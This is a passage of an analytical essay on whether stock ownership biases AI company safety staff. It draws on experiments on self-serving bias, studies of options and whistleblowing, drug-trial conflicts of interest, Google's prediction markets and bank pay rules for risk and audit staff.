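Auditors may also be unwilling to admit that their own money affects their work. To address this, Schneider (2010) used randomised response, a method that hides what any one person has admitted, in *Determining whether there are any Effects of Incentive Compensation and Stock Ownership*. He studied whether bonuses and shares made internal auditors reluctant to carry out extra checks that could lower reported earnings.

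In a simple version, each person privately rolls a die. Anyone who rolls a six answers "yes" whatever the truth, and everyone else answers honestly. If 30% of a group say yes, about 17% of the group did so because of the die, and the researcher can work out that roughly 16% of the honest answers were yes. An outside researcher could use this method to ask safety staff whether they had ever held back from running a test because of what it might find, and then compare the results for staff with large holdings and staff with small ones.

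### Whether people notice their own bias

The agents in Moore's experiments knew their roles had some effect on them, but greatly underestimated it. In the second experiment, the buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' estimate. In the third, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of that estimate, but only 25% were.

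In Mayraz's experiment, the more confident students were also more biased. The gap between farmers and bakers was £628 among the more confident students and £276 among the less confident. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that confident people have better judgment.

Warning people about the bias may not help much either. Babcock and Loewenstein describe an experiment in which they explained self-serving bias to students before giving them the lawsuit to read. The students then expected their opponents to be biased but did not correct their own predictions. Asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. When Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff did this in *Creating Convergence*, the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

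People also seem to judge conflict-of-interest rules more harshly when the rules apply to them. Loewenstein and other researchers asked doctors to assess such rules for medicine and for financial planning, and the doctors were more critical of the rules for their own profession. Carnegie Mellon University reports a similar but stronger pattern among financial planners.

These results are a reason to doubt the Anthropic employee's confidence that equity biased them far less than their job and colleagues did. They do not prove the employee wrong, because in Moore's experiments, working for someone had a stronger effect than pay.

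### Disclosure as a remedy

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether telling people about an adviser's conflict of interest helps them discount the advice. Students guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance, after receiving advice from another student who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Only some of the students advised by the second group learned about this incentive.

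| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | about $16.50 | about $14 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest raised the advisers' suggested figures by about $4. Guessers who were told of the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough to offset the increase, and guessed slightly higher than those who were not told. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers may feel free to exaggerate once they have given fair warning, and may also exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect.

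A follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), found evidence for both reasons. It also found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it beside unbiased advice. A reader of an AI company's safety report would therefore learn more from a second report by someone with no stake than from a note that its authors own shares.

Later experiments had mixed results on how often disclosure backfires. Some found that feedback, penalties or professional norms reduced the harm. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure looks most useful in experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. An honest expert with a hidden bias is harder to discount. In the experiments in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020), advisers again helped clients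 value jars of coins, but they had reputations to protect. Deck and Tracy concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The public can't choose between rival safety teams at the same AI company, so competition offers little protection there.

These results don't justify keeping conflicts secret, because people can't discount a conflict they don't know about, and someone who must disclose a conflict may decide to avoid it. But the experiments do suggest that disclosure is a poor substitute for removing the conflict.

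### How far the results apply to AI safety staff

The experiments used small sums, and most of the participants were students making a few decisions in an afternoon. Safety staff may have millions of dollars at stake and work on the same models for years. Some of these differences should strengthen bias and others should weaken it.

| Difference in AI safety work | Likely effect on bias | Reason |
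|---|---|---|
| Test results are often hard to interpret | Stronger | Mayraz's gap more than doubled on the harder charts |
| Staff spend years working for the company | Stronger | Agents favoured clients they had only just met |
| Staff can run more tests | Weaker | Better evidence leaves less room for wishful thinking |
| Staff could be harmed by a disaster themselves | Weaker | They have a personal reason to find the danger |
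| Many staff care strongly about safety | Weaker | Interest in the work itself can offset an incentive |

The last row has some experimental support. *Counteracting the Directional Influence of Incentives on Auditor Judgment*, a dissertation at Emory University, reports that drawing auditors' attention to what they found rewarding in their work helped offset an incentive to favour one answer.

Training probably protects people less than they would like to think. Moore's auditors had worked in the profession for five years on average, and the more experienced ones answered much as the others did. Safety staff have technical knowledge that the students lacked, which should help most when a test has a clear result.

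The effect of very large sums is harder to predict. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia raised the stakes tenfold and a hundredfold in some sessions, and the order of information mattered about as much as before. But the hundredfold increase brought the commission to only $15. A $44 million holding could tempt someone to lie who wouldn't lie for $15. It could also make the conflict of interest so obvious that a conscientious person takes extra care.

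Repeated decisions improve judgment when people find out how they did, as a weather forecaster does the next day. A tester who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% learns almost nothing when no catastrophe follows the model's release, because that was likely even if the true chance was 10%. Each reassuring report also gives the tester a public position to defend, and people tend to adjust their beliefs to match what they have already said.

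Review by colleagues corrects mistakes that differ from person to person, but it works less well when the reviewers own the same shares, because they then err in the same direction. Mayraz's £452 gap was a difference between the averages of two large groups, so averaging had already cancelled out most of the students' individual mistakes, leaving the bias.

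## Field studies of stock ownership and judgment in other industries

Companies don't give out shares at random, so people who own a lot of stock may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Optimists may look for jobs that pay in stock (selection), and a company may grant more stock because it already has something to hide (reverse causation). Employees who keep their shares may also have good private information that the business is sound. Laboratory experiments avoid these problems, but field studies cover real frauds, years of work and far more money than experimenters can pay.

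### Stock options and whistleblowing

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) found that employees revealed 19% of corporate fraud cases, compared with 14% for auditors and 6% for the SEC. If stock options keep employees quiet, some frauds will last longer or never come out.

In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) looked for this effect among ordinary employees. Companies that misreport their finances usually overstate their performance, which raises the share price, so employees with options gain while the misreporting continues.

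The study covered 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016). It compared them with all companies in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that had no alleged violation. Employees counted as whistleblowers if they had gone to a regulator or the media. Posner (2016) reports the main averages.

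| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary employees, as a share of all the company's stock |
|---|---|
| No alleged violation | 1.62% |
| Violators, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Violators, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Violators, after its discovery | 1.67% |
| Violators with a whistleblower, during the misreporting | 1.37% |
| Violators without a whistleblower, during the misreporting | 2.44% |

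Violators without a whistleblower granted 78% more options than violators with one. Their employees also held more options in total, equal to 6.14% of the company's stock compared with 3.47%. The last two rows can't come from exactly the same sample as the 2.49% figure, because both of their figures are below it.

Rajgopal and his colleagues suggest that managers grant options to discourage whistleblowing. The averages give this only modest support. Before the misreporting began, violators already granted 0.55 percentage points more than the comparison group, about three-fifths of the later gap of 0.87 points. The increase could reflect an attempt to discourage whistleblowing, but it could also reflect rapid hiring or a fashion for options in some industries.

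Options could still keep employees quiet even if no manager intended it, and this matters more for AI companies. An option gives its holder a reason to stay quiet without a written contract like OpenAI's exit agreements, which tied money to silence.

Differences between industries might also explain the link between options and silence. Some of the whistleblowers brought "qui tam" suits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of any money recovered. Dyck and his colleagues found that these rewards influence who detects fraud. The suits require a fraud against the government, so they should be most common in industries such as defence and health care. If companies in those industries also grant fewer options than technology companies, whistleblowing would be more common where options were scarce, even if options had no effect.

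The sample also leaves out frauds that never led to a lawsuit, including any that stayed hidden because options kept everyone quiet, so the true effect may be larger than the averages suggest. The data do not show what employees knew. Those with many options may have noticed a fraud and said nothing, or may have been slower to suspect one.

Call and his colleagues describe their evidence as "circumstantial" and say they cannot rule out every alternative explanation. Sloan agreed in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* and called the evidence "puzzling in several respects". The study found that options and silence were associated at companies accused of fraud, but its design can't separate an effect of the options from other differences between the companies.

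In theory, owning stock could also have the opposite effect. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* notes that a company's long-term value depends partly on stopping fraud early, which should make people with stock more willing to report it. The averages in the table don't fit this argument, perhaps because employees hoped to sell their stock before anyone discovered the fraud.

Anthropic's employees held options on about 1.8 billion shares at its listing, when the company had about 13.4 billion shares. That is roughly 13%, or twice the holdings at the companies where nobody blew the whistle, though Anthropic's figure includes executives. Reporting a fraud also differs from reporting a dangerous model. Exposing a fraud can destroy much of a company's value, while a safety warning may only delay a product, so the warning usually costs employees less. On the other hand, an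 employee who finds false accounts knows that someone has done wrong, while a tester with an ambiguous result can more easily decide there is nothing to report.

Most of these cases predate August 2011, when the SEC began a programme that pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects for securities violations. These payments could exceed what an employee loses on stock options by reporting. An employee who reported a dangerous model would not receive one if the company had described the model honestly to investors.

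### Lawyers and accountants who check their own company

Most of the employees in that study had no duty to look for wrongdoing, but in-house lawyers do. *Executive Lawyers*, by Morse, Wang and Wu, reports that they now serve as executives in 44% of corporations. After a company hired a lawyer as an executive, it had about 50% fewer compliance breaches and 32% fewer monitoring breaches than otherwise expected. Monitoring means policing misconduct inside the company, such as securities fraud.

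Some of these lawyers had pay that rose and fell steeply with the share price. Morse and colleagues (2016) found that they prevented 25% fewer monitoring breaches than a typical lawyer in the same role. If a company would have had 100 breaches without a lawyer, a typical lawyer would prevent 32 of them, and one with high share-linked pay would prevent about 24.

Morse and her colleagues' explanation is that lawyers with this kind of pay spend more time on business strategy and less on watching their colleagues. Equity could weaken oversight in the same way at an AI company, even if the safety staff made every judgment honestly. For example, a safety manager might spend a week helping to prepare a launch instead of running another test.

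The design is stronger than a simple comparison of companies, because it follows the change in breaches after a lawyer arrives. It also compares lawyers from law firms with lawyers from other corporations. But companies choose how to pay the people they hire, and one that wants a dealmaker will probably offer more stock. The stock may then reflect what the job involves, and the same lawyer on a fixed salary might have done just as little monitoring.

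Share-linked pay did not weaken regulatory compliance. This may be because compliance has definite rules and outside inspectors, which make neglect easier to notice. Many judgments about whether a new AI model is safe lack both, so they are more like monitoring.

Accounting work also resembles safety work, since it produces reports that outsiders rely on. Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues (2022), in *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality*, found that companies with relatively well-paid accounting employees tended to produce better financial reports, while reports tended to be worse where this pay depended on results. Both patterns were stronger where senior executives had more to gain from misreporting. That fits Bénabou's view that leaders' beliefs and incentives affect everyone below them, although careful companies may simply prefer to pay their accountants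 a fixed salary. Pay that depends on results can also include cash bonuses, so the finding isn't specific to equity.

Employees can also make a company look better without falsifying anything. *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that companies managed their reported profits more when ordinary employees received more options. They did this through business decisions, such as postponing spending, rather than through accounting estimates. The equivalent in safety work would be testing less, which is harder to spot in a finished report than a false result.

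Holderness and his colleagues tested whether the pattern arose because companies that are short of cash or have overvalued shares pay in options and also try to inflate their profits. Neither explanation accounted for the pattern, but other differences between companies could. The pattern was weaker where monitoring was more intense. Their summary, *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), concludes that monitors should pay closer attention to financial reporting when ordinary employees receive large equity grants.

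### Optimism in Google's prediction markets

Google provides better evidence about beliefs, because it let its employees bet on the company's future. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) covers 270 of Google's internal prediction markets between April 2005 and September 2007, in which 1,463 people took part. Employees could bet on whether a product would be finished on time, how many people would use Gmail or whether Google would open an office in Russia. They traded in a play currency that Google converted into raffle tickets each quarter, and the prizes came to about $25 to $100 per active trader.

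Each bet paid one unit of the currency if the outcome happened, so its price roughly measured how likely traders thought the outcome was. In two-outcome markets, the better outcome for Google traded at an average price of 46% but happened only about 20% of the time. Across all the markets where one outcome was clearly better for Google, traders overpriced those outcomes by about 10 percentage points. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this, because Google's share price more than tripled over the period.

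The bias also changed with the share price. When Google's shares rose by 2%, a fairly ordinary daily move at the time, the bias was about 4 percentage points larger the next day, and then the effect disappeared.

Of the field studies, this one has the best design for showing cause and effect. Employees could not easily predict the next day's share price, so the people trading after a rise should have been much like those trading after a fall. Better information can't easily explain the result. If shares rose because of good news that employees also knew about, the employees would have been right to be more optimistic, and good outcomes would have happened more often. But Cowgill and his colleagues measured only the optimism that turned out to be wrong.

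But the result shows the effect of a rising share price, not of owning shares. Google gave stock to nearly all its employees, so there was no good comparison group without stock. People may also feel cheerful about an employer that is doing well even if they own no stock in it.

Two other details suggest that money was not the main cause. New employees were the most optimistic, though they usually had less to gain than early ones because Google's stock grants had become smaller as it grew. The bias appeared only in markets on outcomes that employees could control, such as finishing projects. Forecasts of demand for Google's products showed none, although demand probably affects the share price more than whether an office opens.

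Google's employees seem to have been overconfident about their own work, whereas the students in Mayraz's experiment were too optimistic about wheat prices, which they could not influence. A rising share price temporarily made the employees' overconfidence worse. Safety staff may be prone to the same overconfidence, since they often judge whether safeguards that they or their colleagues built will work.

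Cowgill and Zitzewitz, in *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention*, looked more directly at the size of employees' holdings. Google surveyed its staff about job satisfaction over three weeks in September 2006. Employees were more satisfied on days when the shares rose, and the effect was much larger for those with large grants. Google had not assigned the grants at random, so employees with large ones might have been moodier to begin with. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found little sign of this. Those employees did not react more strongly to the stock market as a whole, and they did not score as less emotionally stable on a personality test. The economists still say their data can't establish that the grants caused the difference.

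On days when the share price rose, employees were harsher in some judgments, giving lower scores to colleagues' ideas and to job candidates. A typical daily rise reduced an engineering candidate's chance of passing a round of interviews by about 0.8 percentage points. By analogy, good news about the share price might make a safety team more confident in its own safeguards but less patient with a colleague who proposes another month of testing.

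These effects lasted a day or two, so they should matter little for a report that takes weeks to write but could matter more for a release decision made in one meeting. Anthropic's share price moved far more than this in its first two days of trading, so the results from Google can't predict the effect at Anthropic.

The 2008 study also found that opinions spread between people who sat close together. If a colleague ten feet away had bet on an outcome, a trader was 12% to 20% more likely to be on the same side. Google moved its employees to new desks about every 90 days, and the agreement appeared only after they became neighbours, so it was not the result of like-minded people choosing to sit together. Five reviewers in the same room may therefore provide much less than five independent opinions, even apart from any effect of their shares.

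*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) added data from Ford and another large company to the data from Google. Despite their flaws, the markets improved on expert forecasts at all three companies, with average squared errors up to 25% smaller. The most notable bias was optimism at Google, which shrank over time as experienced traders bet against it. Traders learned each quarter whether they had been right, which safety staff rarely do.

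### Researchers with a stake in the drugs they test

A clinical trial resembles a safety test in some ways, because researchers judge a product that a company wants to sell. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues, 2017) examined a random sample of 195 drug trials published in 2013 for payments and other ties between each trial's lead researchers and the drug's manufacturer.

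Of the 132 trials whose lead researchers had such ties, 103 (78%) found that the drug worked as hoped, compared with 33 (52%) of the other 63 trials. The odds of a positive result were 3.2 times as high in the first group, and 3.6 times as high after adjusting for whether industry had funded the trial. Further adjustments for the trial's size, design and medical field made little difference.

Most of these ties were not stock. Only 10% of the researchers reported owning any, while 39% had received payments for advice. Ahn and her colleagues did not analyse stockholders separately. The search also found 34 researchers who had ties to the manufacturer but had not declared them in the paper, although the journal had given them the chance.

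*Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) separated stock from other ties in 509 trials published in three leading medical journals. At least one author owned stock in the funding company in 81 of the trials, and 75% of those favoured the treatment, compared with 40% of the rest. After adjustment for funding and other ties, the odds of a favourable result were 3.5 times as high when an author owned stock. No other kind of tie was still clearly linked to the result.

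Funding alone can't explain this gap. Companies paid for 148 of the trials, and half of those had an author who owned stock. The published totals imply that 73–82% of the company-funded trials with a stockholding author had favourable results, compared with 43–53% of those without one.

Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado found that having a company employee among a trial's authors did not raise the odds of a favourable result once stock was taken into account. In Moore's experiments, by contrast, working for a client caused most of the bias and the type of pay made little difference. Stock may matter more in medicine because a successful trial can raise the share price, while a salary stays the same. But Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado advise caution, because many authors who owned stock were probably also employees, which makes the effects of stock and employment hard to separate.

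Neither study can show that financial ties changed any result. Companies may hire the best researchers, or put their own staff on the trials they most expect to succeed. Researchers may buy a company's stock or agree to advise it because early evidence has convinced them that its drug works. Journals may also be less likely to receive or publish company trials that failed, which would bias the published results even if financial ties affected no one's judgment of the evidence.

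Lundh and Bero (2017) note in *The ties that bind* that other studies of trial authors have reached conflicting results, and suggest that one reason is the overlap between personal ties and industry funding. A review of 178 hand surgery trials, *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found no link between authors' conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder.

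Drug trials also have protections that should limit bias. In Ahn's sample, 94% of the trials were on a public registry, where researchers can record in advance what they plan to measure. In 75%, neither patients nor researchers knew who was receiving the drug. An AI company's testers normally know whose model they are testing, and they can often change a test after seeing the first results. If owning stock influences researchers, it could do so more easily in AI testing than in drug trials.

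## Shareholdings of risk staff, auditors and supervisors in banking

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, banks paid many employees partly in shares, and some executives argued that this made staff care about the bank's long-term health. Researchers could test this claim because some banks lost far more than others in the crisis. Regulators responded to the crisis with new rules on pay for control functions (the risk, compliance and internal audit departments, which check a bank's business rather than run it). Bank examiners and external auditors generally may not own shares in the banks they examine or audit.

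### Employee ownership at Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank with large holdings of mortgages and property, filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. Three weeks later, its chief executive, Richard Fuld, told Congress that employees had owned around 30% of the company and that this had aligned their interests with those of other shareholders (Fuld, 2008, *Statement of Richard S. Fuld, Jr*). He said the bank had wanted employees to "think, act and behave like shareholders" (The Washington Times, 2008).

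Lehman's market value reached $45 billion in 2007. A 30% staff stake was then worth about $13.5 billion, an average of $480,000 for each of its 28,000 employees. The estimated mean for Anthropic's employees at its listing was about 90 times as large, although they held a smaller share of their company, roughly 15% counting all options and similar claims.

According to The Tech's *For Lehman Employees, The Collapse is Personal* (2008), Lehman employees received between 10% and 60% of their pay in stock, which took several years to vest. The share price fell from $86.18 in early 2007 to $4.22 four days before the bankruptcy. A week before that low, when the price was $16, many employees still expected Fuld to save the bank. Some had kept shares by choice. One former executive told Fortune (*A top Lehman exec's lament*, 2008) that his children's education fund was still in Lehman stock when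 the stock became worthless.

The investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed six months before Lehman Brothers. NCEO's *Bear Stearns and Employee Ownership* estimates that individual employees held about 27% of its stock, not counting shares in a company-wide plan. Macaskill writes in *Cultural leanings mask conflict at heart of investment banking industry* that Bear Stearns and Lehman had the highest employee ownership of any investment bank. Their failures show that a large employee stake is not enough to keep a bank safe, but they can't show that the shares made anyone reckless, since both banks were also smaller than their main rivals and heavily exposed to mortgages.

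Fuld, by contrast, said in his first public speech after the crisis that Lehman had employed 27,000 risk managers, "because they all owned a piece of the firm". Financial Advisor's *Ex-Lehman CEO Fuld Says 27,000 Employees Were Risk Managers* points out that he had removed some of the people who warned him. Michael Gelband, the head of fixed income, lost his job in 2007 after arguing that Lehman should slow down on real estate. Madelyn Antoncic, the head of risk management, wanted to hedge some of the property investments and ended up in an administrative post.

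Both presumably owned a lot of Lehman stock and still spoke up, but Fuld did not listen to them despite owning far more.

### Chief executives' stakes and bank losses

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2009) studied 95 US banks and other lenders with combined assets of about $12 trillion. At the median bank, the chief executive held stock and options worth more than eight times their total pay for 2006.

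Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each stake by how many dollars the chief executive would gain if the share price rose by 1%. They then compared this with the bank's share returns from mid-2007 to the end of 2008, allowing for differences in market value, recent returns and the ratio of book value to market value. Banks whose chief executives had larger stakes did worse. Because the stakes varied so widely, the calculation used their logarithms:

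Difference in return = −0.062 × difference in ln(stake)

A stake about 4.7 times as large (one standard deviation, or 1.54, in the logarithm) predicted a share return about 9.6 percentage points lower. Return on equity, a measure of profit, was also 10.5 points lower. Neither cash bonuses nor the extra risk-taking incentive from options had a clear link to share returns after the other differences were accounted for.

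Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that chief executives with large stakes took risks they wrongly believed would pay off for shareholders. The study can't prove that the stakes caused the risks, because an ambitious chief executive might both want more stock and prefer a riskier strategy. But the banks whose chief executives owned the most stock did not do better than others, as they should have if owning stock had made chief executives much more careful.

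The stakes of the next four highest-paid executives had no clear link to the bank's results. This fits the earlier cost formula for safety warnings, in which a stake matters most to someone with power over the decision. The data don't identify risk staff separately, so the result can't show whether stock affected the people whose job was to warn.

Most chief executives do not seem to have expected the crisis. More than three-quarters reported no sales of shares they had held at the end of 2006, and a search of trading records found no one who had hedged. On average they lost $31.5 million on shares that had been worth $61.5 million. The median loss was $5.1 million.

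### Money taken out before the collapse

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call the opposing view the "Managerial Incentives Hypothesis", which holds that pay encouraged executives to take risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2009) argues that executives' large losses in 2008, which seem to count against this hypothesis, leave out the shares they had already sold. The paper adds up cash bonuses and share sales for the top five executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman from 2000 to 2008.

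| Top five executives, in 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value left after the collapse | $29 million | None |
| Holdings at the start of 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
| Net gain over the period | about $664 million | about $413 million |

Fuld's shares lost $931 million from their peak, but he had already received about $461 million from selling stock and $62 million in bonuses. Neither bank took back any bonus. Executives at both had to wait about five years to sell most stock awards, but long-serving executives could sell an old award each year as they received a new one. Both executive teams sold more shares between 2000 and 2007 than they still held in 2008.

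Being able to sell part of a stake can reverse an incentive. Suppose that ignoring a danger keeps a company's share price 8% higher for five years, but leaves a 10% chance that the company then fails. An executive who has to keep a $10 million stake throughout would end up with $9.72 million on average, and so loses by ignoring the danger. If the executive can sell half the stake at the higher price, the average rises to $10.26 million, which is a gain. As Anthropic's lock-up ends, its staff will move closer to the position of the executive who can sell, for any danger that takes years to appear.

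Bebchuk and colleagues don't claim that these incentives caused the collapse. They accept that the executives did not foresee it, given how many shares they kept, and that executives who saw no risk would have behaved the same way under any pay scheme. The executives would also have been much richer if the banks had survived. The two studies are therefore compatible. Fahlenbrach and Stulz show that few chief executives sold out just before the crisis, while Bebchuk and colleagues show that at two banks, years of earlier sales had made failure less costly to the executives.

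### Mortgage managers and their own homes

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), whose early results Bénabou cited, Cheng, Raina and Xiong used property records to investigate whether people on Wall Street knew about the danger, which is a separate question from whether they had a reason to ignore it. They sampled 400 people from a 2006 conference on securitisation, which turns mortgages into tradable securities. Most were mid-level managers who bought, sold or priced these products. The comparison groups were 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law.

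If the mortgage managers had known that house prices were about to crash, they would probably have sold homes before 2007, or at least avoided buying more, but they did neither. In 2005 they made about 12 purchases of a second home or a more expensive one per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 among the analysts and 8 among the lawyers. The gap with the analysts remained after adjusting for age and for already owning several homes, but the gap with the lawyers could have been due to chance. In each year from 2004 to 2006, the managers were also slightly less likely than the analysts to sell a home without replacing it.

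Rising income might explain some of the purchases. Among managers who bought homes, average income was 37% higher in the boom than before it, compared with 16% for the analysts. But people who expected their bonuses to disappear would buy cheaper homes relative to their income, and the managers did not. They later sold many of the homes they had bought during the boom, and their property investments as a whole did worse than those of either comparison group.

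This is fairly strong evidence of mistaken belief, since people have good reason to be careful when buying their own homes. But Cheng and his colleagues note that bad incentives can distort beliefs, and that their tests can't distinguish this from an honest mistake. The managers also were not subprime borrowers, so their purchases are better evidence of their views on house prices in general than on the particular loans they sold.

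Cheng and his colleagues preferred homes to company shares as evidence of people's beliefs because loyalty may stop people from selling their employer's stock. Loyalty may also explain why some Anthropic staff kept their shares in the early 2026 tender offer. A private decision like buying a house would be better evidence of their beliefs, but it is hard to think of one that depends directly on whether a model is safe.

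### Pay rules for control functions

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, set the basic international standard in 2009. Its principles call for banks to pay risk and compliance staff independently of the business areas they oversee, and well enough to attract experienced people. These staff should be judged mainly on the goals of their own function, so a risk officer's bonus should not rise because the trading desk they check had a profitable year.

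Under the same standards, banks should pay senior executives, and other employees who can greatly affect the bank's risk, largely in shares or similar instruments, so that they lose money if their decisions turn out badly. A head of risk is subject to both rules.

EU law contains the same tension. The Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to pay control staff for meeting the objectives of their function, whatever the results of the businesses they control. It also requires staff with a material effect on the bank's risk, including managers of control functions, to take at least half of their variable pay in shares or certain other instruments. Banks must normally defer at least 40% of this variable pay for four years or more.

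A head of risk at a large EU bank who earns a salary of €400,000 and a bonus of €200,000 must receive at least €100,000 of the bonus in shares or similar instruments. Many junior risk analysts would be exempt because they don't have a material effect on the bank's risk. The law also exempts small banks, and people whose variable pay is no more than €50,000 and no more than a third of their total pay.

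The two rules can coexist because one governs the size of the award and the other its form. The head of risk earns the €200,000 by meeting control objectives, and the mortgage desk's profits should not increase that amount. But once the bank has awarded the shares, those profits can raise their value, so the head of risk can gain from the success of a business they may have to restrain.

The European Banking Authority's 2021 guidelines partly reduce the problem. Under the guidelines, pay for control staff should be mostly fixed, and their bonuses should depend mainly on control objectives, though the bank's overall results may play some part. When setting bonuses, banks should also disregard the results of business decisions that control staff took part in, such as approving a new product. Releasing an AI model is a decision of this kind, and people who approve a release and hold shares in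 the company gain if investors like the launch.

EU banks can also pay staff in debt that loses its value, or turns into shares, when the bank runs short of capital. Staff paid this way would lose money in a crisis but gain much less than a shareholder from a boom, so such debt suits a head of risk better than shares do.

The UK kept the EU's principle on control functions after Brexit, and its regulators still require senior staff to take at least half of their variable pay in shares or other instruments. In October 2025 they relaxed the rules on when bonuses are paid, in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025), issued jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. ISS's *October 2025 UK Bankers' Remuneration Rules Update* (2025) calculates that the most senior bankers had effectively waited up to eight years for the last part of a bonus. The longest required wait is now four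 years, and the first deferred payment can come after one year.

Banks also no longer have to split both the immediate and the deferred parts of a bonus equally between cash and instruments such as shares, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators finalise rules on remuneration reforms* (2025). They can pay more of the immediate part in cash and more of the deferred part in shares. The rules became mandatory in January 2026 for banks whose performance year follows the calendar year, according to A&O Shearman's *UK bankers' remuneration reform*. A UK head of risk now has money tied to the bank for less time, so they have less temptation to protect the share price but also lose less if they miss a danger that appears slowly.

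The United States has no binding equivalent. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required six agencies to write a joint rule against pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. The agencies missed the April 2011 deadline. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Waiting for the Fed Banker Incentive Compensation Rulemaking* attributes the long delay to strong opposition from the banking industry.

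The six agencies published a full draft in 2016, which the SEC's *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* (2016) summarises. The draft would have required larger institutions to pay control staff independently of the performance of the businesses they monitored. It also treated chief risk officers as senior executives, so at the largest institutions part of their deferred pay would have been in shares or similar instruments. Stock options would have counted towards the required deferral only up to 15% of a person's incentive pay.

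Four of the six agencies proposed the rule again in May 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *Some US Regulators Repropose Joint Rule on Incentive-Based Compensation* (2024). The law requires all six to act together, but the SEC and the Federal Reserve did not join. In September 2025 the SEC moved the rule to its long-term agenda, which *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025) treated as the end of the effort for now. US regulators had issued guidance in 2010 advising banks not to base control staff's bonuses substantially on the results of the units they review, but banks can ignore guidance more easily than a rule.

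### Examiners, auditors and rating analysts

The rules for external auditors and supervisors are much simpler, because neither group needs a stake in a bank's success. They generally may not own shares in the banks they examine.

| Outside checker | People covered by the ban | What they may not own |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank supervisor | Covered employees, their spouses and minor children | Shares or debt securities of any commercial bank or its holding company |
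| External auditor of a US-listed company | The audit firm, the audit team, its supervisors, other partners in the lead partner's office, and their immediate families | Any direct investment in the company, including shares, bonds and options |
| US credit rating analyst | The rating agency, analysts who help decide the rating and those who approve it | Securities of the company or other issuer they rate |

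The examiner's ban covers every bank, including those the examiner never visits. This removes a financial reason to favour the industry as a whole, or to harm one bank to help another. An equivalent ban in AI would stop a person who checks Anthropic's models from owning shares in OpenAI. The auditors' ban is narrower. An auditor who works in another office and has no connection with the client may be able to own its shares, though many firms set stricter rules.

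EU rules for rating analysts go further than the US ban by also forbidding trading in securities of issuers within an analyst's field. Examiners and rating analysts can usually own diversified funds, in which any one bank or issuer is only a small part.

Bans also need enforcement. In January 2000, the SEC published an outside consultant's report on the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Almost half of the firm's US partners had admitted breaking the independence rules at least once, and staff reported more than 8,000 violations. Almost half of these involved investments, bank accounts or insurance products connected with a client. Many were probably careless, but they suggest that a signed promise to own no shares is unreliable unless someone checks accounts.

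A ban on shareholdings also does not remove every financial interest. Rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities before the financial crisis, although an international code from 2004 called for analysts to take no part in rating issuers whose securities they owned. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Banks chose which agency to hire and paid for the ratings, so an agency that was too strict could lose business. Moody's was a listed company, and its employees could own its shares.

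Lehman's supervisors had no pay tied to its share price either. Fuld testified that SEC and Federal Reserve staff were regularly in Lehman's offices during 2008, reviewing its risk reports and property valuations. He had an obvious reason to share the blame, but if his account is roughly right, supervisors with no financial stake in Lehman saw much of the evidence and did not prevent its failure.

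### How far bank rules fit AI companies

Bank pay rules distinguish between one business area and the whole bank. A compliance officer who blocks a product on one trading desk may barely affect the share price of a bank with hundreds of other businesses. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the value of a share depends almost entirely on the product that safety staff check, so paying them in shares conflicts with the principle that pay should not depend on the business being checked.

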